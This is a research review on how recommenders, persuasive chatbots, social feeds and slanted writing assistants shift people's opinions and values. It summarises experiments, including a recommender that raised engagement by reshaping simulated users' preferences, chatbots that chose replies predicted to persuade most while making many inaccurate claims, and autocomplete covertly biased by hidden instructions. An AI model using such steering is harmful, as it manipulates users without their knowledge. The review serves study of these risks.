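A company can reduce its prediction error by predicting people better as they are now or by changing them so that they fit its predictions. Existing data are enough to estimate the first effect but generally not the second, because nobody has yet seen how people behave under the new model.

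An election forecast shows the difference between predicting an outcome and steering it. Suppose voters like to back a winner, and a candidate's actual support is always 30% plus half the published forecast. A forecaster who wants to be accurate should publish 60%, because actual support will then be 60%. A forecaster who wants the candidate to win should publish 100%, which would be wrong but would raise support to 80%. Both need to know how voters respond to forecasts. If every past forecast was 60%, the record can't show what a forecast of 100% would do.

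Steering also requires enough power over a population. *Performative Power* (2022) describes how a firm with that power can push people towards behaviour it prefers, while a weaker firm can only learn how they already behave and adapt to it. The paper notes that this distinction between learning and steering applies to goals in general, not just to accurate prediction.

Acting on people can also make the evidence about them less reliable. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A campaigner who tested messages only on existing supporters could be misled in this way.

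### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see, have much better data for this purpose. A platform can record the many different recommendations it makes to many people and what each person does next.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used such records to train a model of how users' preferences change. They simulated the users so that they could check the model against the users' true preferences. They then compared recommenders with different goals. One maximised immediate engagement and another long-run engagement. A third also pursued long-run engagement, but was penalised for moving users away from their original preferences or from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

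The table shows how well each recommender's choices suited the users, judged by three sets of preferences. The recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender's goal | Preferences users ended up with | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
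| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by changing what the simulated users wanted. It drove them towards preferences that made them more predictable, because predictable users were easier to engage. Judged by their original preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value.

Carroll and colleagues also trained the long-run recommender using only their learned model of users, then tested it on the simulated users. It still reached 6.40 and moved them even further from their original preferences. This is the clearest demonstration here that planning against a learned model of people can shift the people it represents. With a different goal, the same learned model also worked for training the protective recommender, which reached 5.48.

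The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they assumed they knew how users choose between items. They also drew their training data from a mixture of recommenders, a kind of variation that history lacks. Real users may respond quite differently, and a later section covers experiments on live feeds.

A system can have an incentive to steer people even when nobody has chosen a direction. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, showing Bob conspiracy theories for the first time loses the system 100 points because he dislikes them, but it also converts him, so each later showing gains 100 points. Over three or more steps, a system rewarded only for Bob's satisfaction at each moment does best by converting him. The paper proves a more general result for a simple class of cases. If people would be more satisfied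 on average after being changed, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve this, since clickbait can increase the system's reward immediately. The paper compares eight possible goals, including satisfying the person's original preferences and satisfying their final ones, and finds faults in all of them. The most cautious goal allows the AI system to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the system's only option would be to do nothing.

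Systems can influence people even when their designers assume that preferences never change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a common type of recommender built on this assumption and treats its effects on users as unintended.

Other researchers steer users' interests on purpose. *Influential Recommender System* (2022) proposes leading users gradually towards an item they did not originally want. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) uses a similar idea to counter filter bubbles, in which people see only more of what they already like. It reports guiding interests towards a target with a reasonable loss of accuracy. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) points out that these methods can fail if users stray from the planned sequence.

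According to *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), most of this work does not clearly specify how to choose the target. ProgressGym also leaves this unspecified in $U$. But an interest in a new type of film is very different from a new moral value, so success with one is weak evidence about the other.

### Choosing whom to influence and how far

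People also influence each other, so a planner might try to persuade a few of them and let the change spread. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) studied which people to persuade first to start the largest possible cascade. Checking every combination is impractical, since there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 people out of 1,000. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

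They also proved that, in the models they studied, adding people one at a time and always choosing the person who would extend the cascade most achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each person adds less when the group already chosen is larger.

This result assumes the planner already knows the transition rule, meaning who is connected to whom and how likely each person is to pass the idea on. In the basic models, people also never give up an idea once they adopt it, which is more plausible for buying a product than for holding a moral belief.

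In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what a ruling elite would want public opinion to look like. In his model, the elite needs majority support to carry out its preferred policy and can pay to change how many people support that policy. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. The model leaves the elite's aims open, so it covers both a government that wants to help everyone and one that wants to enrich itself.

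Suppose getting its way is worth 1 unit to the elite, and moving a share $x$ of the public costs $25x^2$. If the elite cares only about the present decision, it is willing to move up to 20% of the public, because $25\times0.2^2=1$. If better technology cuts the cost to $4x^2$, the limit rises to 50%, which is enough to win a majority from any starting point.

In Kunievsky's model, a planner's best strategy need not be to convert everyone. An elite that expects its aims to change has a reason to keep the public evenly divided, because it can then easily win a majority for either policy. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never pushes opinion further from an even split, and that opinion moves towards one faster when persuasion is easier. With two rival elites the result can reverse, since each may want a larger majority that the other would find hard to overturn. The model has only two policies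 and uses no data on real campaigns, so we can't tell from it how strong these incentives are.

### How long a shift lasts

Suppose that a campaign adds $g$ percentage points of support each year, and a share $r$ of its past effect survives from one year to the next. After $n$ years, the total shift is

$$g+gr+gr^2+\dots+gr^{n-1}=g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

If $r$ is below 1, the shift approaches $g/(1-r)$ as the campaign continues. With $g=2$ and $r=0.4$, the long-run shift is 3.3 points. With $r=0.9$, it is 20 points, although the campaign is no more persuasive in any single year. Five years after the campaign ends, 11.8 points of the larger shift remain, but almost nothing of the smaller one.

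The larger shift builds up over time, reaching 8.2 points after five years and 17.6 after twenty. The formula also assumes that each year's campaign works equally well, but the easiest people to persuade may change their minds first, and opponents may respond.

Short follow-ups provide little information about $r$. If an effect fades at a constant rate, 96.5% of it remains after two weeks when yearly survival is 0.4, and 99.6% remains when yearly survival is 0.9. For a 10-point effect, the difference is about 0.3 points, which would be hard to detect in most experiments. An effect that persists for two weeks is therefore compatible with a long-run shift of 3 points or of 20.

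If people who change their minds go on to persuade others, $r$ can rise to 1 or more, and the total then keeps growing until no one is left to persuade. The feedback model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* has a similar threshold. Each time beliefs pass from the users to the AI adviser and back, their weight is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the group approached the truth when this factor was 0.9, but settled on a false answer in every run when it was 1.1.

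Above the threshold in that model, early errors carry far more weight than later evidence, so someone who controlled the adviser could presumably have a large effect with a small push at the start. Nobody in the model is trying to steer, and Qiu and colleagues did not test a deliberate push.

In a more lifelike simulation, a language model played 100 people who consulted an "authority" on questions from a Reddit debating forum. The authority knew only what the group already believed. One question was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The simulated people started out divided and ended up clustered near one extreme, and something similar happened on the three other questions. But the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that might have changed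 their minds.

The fall in variety among real users after new GPT versions is weaker evidence. When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers are not certain what caused the drops.

Research on mixed groups of people and AI systems gives some reason to doubt that views will always converge. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed groups kept a better balance between creativity and variety. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions become less polarised in mixed networks.

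*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says that no one has studied the full loop, in which AI changes people's behaviour and later systems learn from the result. Developers can remove AI-written text from their training data, but they can't recover what people would have thought without AI. The missing transition rule will also become harder to estimate, because new records of human values will increasingly reflect the influence of AI systems trained on such records.

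## What AI persuasion experiments show

Experiments can supply some of the evidence missing from the historical record, because the researchers decide who hears which message. In recent experiments, AI systems have talked with many tens of thousands of people. These conversations reliably shift opinions on policy and get some people to act. There is much less evidence that they shift moral values.

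### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these projects, three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, including healthcare, immigration and climate policy. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterward, participants' agreement averaged 9.4 points higher than that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

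The team then varied one thing at a time to see what made the models more persuasive. The table shows each gain next to the effect it was added to, as Hackenburg and colleagues report in the version accepted by *Science*.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Newer developer training of the same model (GPT-4o) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
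| Choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all in the same way for conversation, but size made no reliable difference among commercial models, whose developers use different training methods.

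At each turn, the system writes at least 12 candidate replies. A second model predicts how far each would move the person's opinion, and the system sends the one predicted to move it most. This method raised the opinion change produced by a small open-weights model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from about 6 points to about 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to pick its replies, which the team had trained on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

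The team also compared eight instructions for the model. The most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Two did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's core values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the person's views before offering any argument. Both techniques are well known among human campaigners, and both are closer to moral discussion than a list of facts is.

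Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions. Making more claims also lowered accuracy. Overall, an AI fact-checker whose scores closely tracked those of professionals rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that the team expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

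False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive, though. When the team told one model to make up information, the model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors probably occur because the models make so many claims so quickly.

More recent experiments support the main finding but qualify the advice about facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, the same instruction to use facts made no clear difference on average, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13. The models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted under a minute and the conversation took about seven turns,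 so some of the models' advantage may come from the extra time.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

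The AI only tied with the coached group when it was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much relevant material it can produce in a short conversation. There is little sign that it understands people better than a good debater does.

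### Tailored messages or one good message

The *Levers* experiments give only weak support to the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each person. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other facts. The researchers tried putting this information in the model's instructions, training the model on it, and using it to choose replies. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

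This is an increase of about 5%, so a campaign could get the same total change by giving the untailored version to about 5% more people, without collecting anyone's personal data.

Other studies differ on how much tailoring helps. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages matched to people's personalities or values beat generic ones, while *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment that found only modest gains over a well-written general message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A campaigner with unreliable data could therefore do worse with tailored appeals than with generic ones.

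All this concerns information that the model has before the conversation starts. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot that knows nothing about someone can still answer whatever objection they raise, which may be part of why conversation is around 3 points more persuasive than a written message. The *Levers* experiments also used only a short profile, so they don't show what an assistant could do with months of someone's private conversations.

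### Changing minds and getting people to act

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show why a campaigner can't judge success by opinions alone. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The team collected 17,950 responses in all. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. The conversations also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition, by an average of 8 pence in the first experiment.

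The attitude effects did not predict these behaviour effects. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate link is still possible, as is a fairly strong one in the second experiment.

In the second experiment, presenting facts and evidence was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments increased it by 20.6. A combined strategy, which let the model choose freely among all the techniques, had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

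The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. One of the petitions was about the suffering of mother pigs. A chatbot could collect thousands of signatures for it from people who already disliked the way farms treat pigs, without changing the public's view of animals. Someone trying to engineer moral change could easily mistake those signatures for success.

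But mobilising people who already agree may also matter for moral change. Abolition needed people who would sign petitions and join campaigns as well as people who privately thought slavery was wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports another experiment, in which AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

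### Do the conversations change moral values?

Supplying facts was the most effective way to change opinions in the *Levers* experiments. But facts can change someone's view of a policy without changing what they care about, so a test of values has to measure moral judgements directly, ideally ones the chatbot never discussed.

Teng and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a chatbot argued against participants' moral judgments of scenarios such as nepotism. When participants had rated an act below the midpoint of a nine-point scale, the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. When they had rated it above the midpoint, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1.

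The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which weakens the design because extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again, even without a chatbot. The scenarios discussed with the neutral chatbot don't fully control for this, since their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the problem out, but a stronger design would choose the direction of persuasion at random.

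They also suggest that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because the participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person. After reading an AI's counterargument, 32% of participants reversed their judgement about diverting the trolley towards one person, and 37% reversed theirs about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. No group received the same arguments from a person, so it isn't clear how much the AI itself contributed. Many people are also unsure about these dilemmas to begin with, so their answers are easier to change than settled convictions.

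The best evidence of a wider change comes from the second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans. After discussing moral dilemmas with a chatbot that stressed either moral rules or overall well-being, participants judged 11 proposed policies that the chatbot had not mentioned. The rule-based chatbot made people more inclined to follow moral rules, and this shift was linked to less willingness to vote for any of the 11. The well-being chatbot also shifted people's general outlook, but this had no consistent effect on their policy views.

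The rejected policies included gun restrictions and abortion rights, but also the death penalty and harsher interrogation of terrorists, so the chatbot had not moved people to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues think it made them more reluctant to approve any change that might break a moral rule. This would be a clumsy tool for promoting a particular reform, because a campaign to make people more principled could turn them against the reform.

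The policy result is also less certain than the change in outlook. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much of the chatbot's effect on policy views passed through people's moral inclinations. They could randomly assign the chatbots but not the inclinations, so some other difference between people might explain part of the link between inclinations and policy views. They nevertheless warn of covert "moral engineering", in which the design of an AI system shapes its users' moral beliefs.

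A change in values might also show up in people's prejudices. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss transgender rights with Americans, using arguments matched to each person's moral outlook. For example, it talked about equal treatment with people who cared most about fairness, and about the views of medical bodies with people who valued authority. Compared with people who had no conversation, those who talked to GPT-4o became about 4 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, more supportive of transgender rights and more willing to act for them.

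The effect tended to be larger when the chatbot's arguments were closer to a person's own values. But no group heard a general argument, so the experiment can't show that the matching caused the larger effect. The chatbot also appealed to existing values to win support for a policy, which doesn't require those values to change.

Some conversations improve relations between groups by correcting factual mistakes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American partisans talk to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. Democrats had thought that Republicans were hostile to green products, when the average Republican was mildly favourable. After talking to the chatbot for ten minutes, Democrats were better informed and felt warmer towards Republicans. In another experiment, the team had people choose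 between a real conversation with a political opponent and three minutes of reflecting on their own death. Among those who had talked to such a chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of a control group.

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment with 658 white Americans, in which GPT-4o encouraged some of them to see Latin American immigrants as part of a shared group. Those participants drew a weaker line between "us" and "them" than a control group did, but the researchers stress that this doesn't necessarily change how people treat immigrants.

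### How long the effects last

The follow-up results are mixed. The table compares effects immediately after the conversation with those measured later. Some effects are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| What the experiment measured | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policies | Full effect | 36–42% left after a month |
| Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 9.8 points | 1.0 point after a week |
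| Warmth towards transgender people | 3.9 points | 1.7 points after a week |
| Willingness to act for transgender rights | 0.23 standard deviations | 0.04 after a week |
| Agreement with transgender rights | 0.09 standard deviations | 0.09 after a week |
| Inclination to follow moral rules | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
| Inclination to maximise well-being | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |

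(The last two rows compare people who used the rule-based chatbot with people who used the one that stressed well-being.)

The increase in Democrats' warmth towards Republicans faded most, with about nine-tenths of it gone within a week. None of the one-week figures in the table is clearly different from zero. But Lira Luttges and colleagues also used a method better suited to their data, and estimated that about a fifth of the original change in warmth remained after a week, mainly among the strongest partisans.

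The effect on agreement with transgender rights may have lasted, so the common description of the transgender rights results as short-lived is only partly right. The estimate hardly changed at the follow-up, but Crabtree and colleagues had lost more than half of their participants by then. Their later estimates are therefore much less precise, and the follow-up was too small to show whether the effect lasted.

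In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, most of the shift in moral inclinations remained after two weeks. This would be worrying if it were true of values in general, but people may have remembered their earlier answers. A larger experiment found a lasting change in a general trait. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people, some of whom had a conversation meant to make them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Their lead over the control group in intellectual humility was as large after two weeks as it had been at first.

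Human canvassers have produced longer-lasting changes. Crabtree and colleagues cite a field experiment in which doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The effect on British policy opinions shrank by about 60% in a month. At that rate, almost nothing would remain after a year, though the decline may well slow down. Repeated conversations might build up a larger effect, but Lira Luttges and colleagues leave this to future work.

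### Who would have these conversations?

Most of these experiments paid their participants, which is the main reason to doubt that the effects would carry over to ordinary life. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the experiments still measure the effect only on people who are already listening.

Participants in the *Levers* experiments could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which is some evidence that they were interested. Outside a survey, though, a political chatbot competes with everything else a person could be doing. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, and note that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have.

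Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how much American partisans dislike talking about immigration with someone from the other party. They offered participants a choice between three minutes of this conversation and a period of reflecting on their own death. On average, participants found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of reflection. They disliked it less when an AI replaced the human opponent, finding it as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes of reflection.

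Tappin (2025), one of the *Levers* researchers, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach usually matters more than technique. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, if a conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 1% of the public has it, the average shift across the public is 0.1 points. A short message that moves opinion by 6 points but reaches 10% of the public produces an average shift of 0.6 points.

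This is a serious obstacle for an outside campaigner, who has to find an audience first, but much less of one for a company that runs a popular chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid. The chatbots that shifted moral inclinations in Lyu and colleagues' experiments never mentioned a policy. A company could have a similar influence through how its assistant answers ordinary questions about right and wrong, although its users would choose the topics and could leave whenever they liked.

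## How platform design shifts attitudes

A social media company decides which posts its users see, so it can shift their opinions without writing a message. Some experiments on real feeds have slightly changed users' feelings towards political opponents and their opinions on current events, though several large experiments found no measurable effect. None has shown a change in moral values.

### How ranking works

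Platforms usually order posts by a score. In a simple version, the system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability $p$ by a weight $w$, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}=w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}}+w_{\text{reply}}\,p_{\text{reply}}.$$

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post about how pigs live on farms, and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry post attacking pig farmers, the chances are 6% and 4%. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the calm post scores 0.11 and the angry one 0.10, so the calm post comes first. If the company raises the weight on replies to 10, the scores become 0.20 and 0.46, and the angry post comes first, even though the posts are the same.

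Seeing many posts of one kind can change people's beliefs by giving them facts and arguments for one side. It can also make them feel warmer or colder towards a group, or change their impression of what everyone else thinks. Someone who sees twenty posts a day in favour of banning fur may conclude that most people want a ban, even if the system has buried just as many posts against it. The experiments below mostly measured beliefs and feelings, so there is less evidence about this last effect.

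### Experiments on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that changed people's feeds on X without the company's help. The figures here come from the 2024 version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. The team counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these signs.

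The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. After three days with an ordinary feed, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, which cut their exposure to these posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day to other participants' feeds, which increased their exposure by 23%.

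Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those shown more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the range of uncertainty around each one almost reaches zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with three years or slightly more of the long-term change in hostility between American parties.

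The extension also placed short surveys in the feed to record people's mood as they scrolled. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. At the end of the study, the researchers found no clear difference in emotions, but the difference in warmth towards the other party remained. A change in feelings about the other party can therefore outlast a change in mood by at least a day. The experiment can't show whether values changed, because the researchers asked about personal values only at the start.

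Few participants noticed the intervention. When the team asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the team had not made.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking system. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts, hid some of them and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

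People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative opinions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

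Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no clear effect on these opinions, even though this part of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. The algorithmic feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds would then contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore keeps seeing much of what it introduced. But people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

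Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards the two parties. People can also change their opinion of a prosecution or a war without changing their values.

### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Several experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election found no comparable effects. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. About 40,000 volunteers took part, according to ABS-CBN News' *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs*. Those given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and attitudes did not change detectably.

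*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly see posts from their own side. For three months, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's politics. This reduced such content from 54% to 36% of what participants saw. Across 23,377 users, none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including feelings about the parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Participants partly counteracted the change by reacting more often to the like-minded posts that still reached them.

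### Why the results differ

| Change to the feed | Length | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: hostile posts moved up or down | 1 week | Not a main outcome | Shifted by about 2 points |
| X: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Became more conservative | No clear change |
| X: algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Facebook and Instagram: algorithm switched off | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
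| Facebook: fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |

The content each team changed probably matters more than how long the experiments ran. The shortest experiment found an effect and the two longest did not, so length doesn't explain the pattern. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to turn people against the other party, which made up about 11% of what participants normally saw, and the extension removed nearly all of them. Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources whatever they posted, political or not. The share of uncivil posts in people's feeds fell only from 3.2% to 2.8%.

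Facebook also had less political content to begin with. It made up about 7% of what the typical user saw in 2020, whereas Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts at the top of their participants' X feeds as political. The definitions of political content differ, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

Another difference is whether the change added something or took it away. Switching off an algorithm after years of use may come too late if people keep following the accounts they found through it. Nyhan and colleagues, who chose to reduce like-minded content for ethical reasons, also warn that this might calm people less than increasing such content would inflame them. But removing hostile posts on X did make people feel warmer, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

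The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. If so, moral values would presumably change at least as slowly as political identity.

The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources was also a poor test of whether a platform could push everyone in one direction. The researchers scored people's opinions by how closely they matched those of their own side, so if liberals and conservatives had both moved to the right, the two changes would have partly cancelled out. The researchers had no reason to expect such a shift, because they were showing each side less of its own material.

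The findings also differ less than they seem to. The opinion shifts on X were between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more, so their data are compatible with effects slightly smaller than the largest ones on X, though most of their estimates were close to zero. And platforms can change their ordinary feeds during an experiment. Meta made dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the 2020 election, so the control group in the chronological-feed experiment may not have had a typical feed.

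I think these experiments show that ranking can change some opinions, but not that it does so reliably. Using a feed to change a particular value would require knowing which posts affect it, and so far researchers have learned this only for hostility between parties.

### Writing assistants that lean one way

AI products can also influence opinion through the words they suggest. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their text. The researchers made the assistant favour one side by inserting hidden instructions around what the user had typed, without training the model further.

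People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue, in any given sentence, for the side their assistant favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant with the opposite slant moved opinion in the other direction by a similar amount.

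Participants did more than accept suggestions to finish quickly. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant affected even the posts of people who took four to six minutes. Most also failed to notice its slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

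This experiment left open whether the assistant worked simply by giving people new arguments, and whether a warning could have protected them. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments.

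In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests moved nearly half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. That is slightly more than a tenth of the scale's length, similar to the average effect of the persuasive conversations in the *Levers* experiments. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

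Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing on their own. The list had a weaker effect than the assistant, so new information can't be the full explanation. People may work out what they think partly from what they have just written, or they may adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting it. The suggestions may also leave one side's arguments fresher in people's minds. The researchers did not design the experiments to tell these explanations apart.

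In the second experiment, the team recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, opinions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. Warning some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote did not reduce the effect, nor did telling others immediately afterwards. About three-quarters of those with a biased assistant still called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

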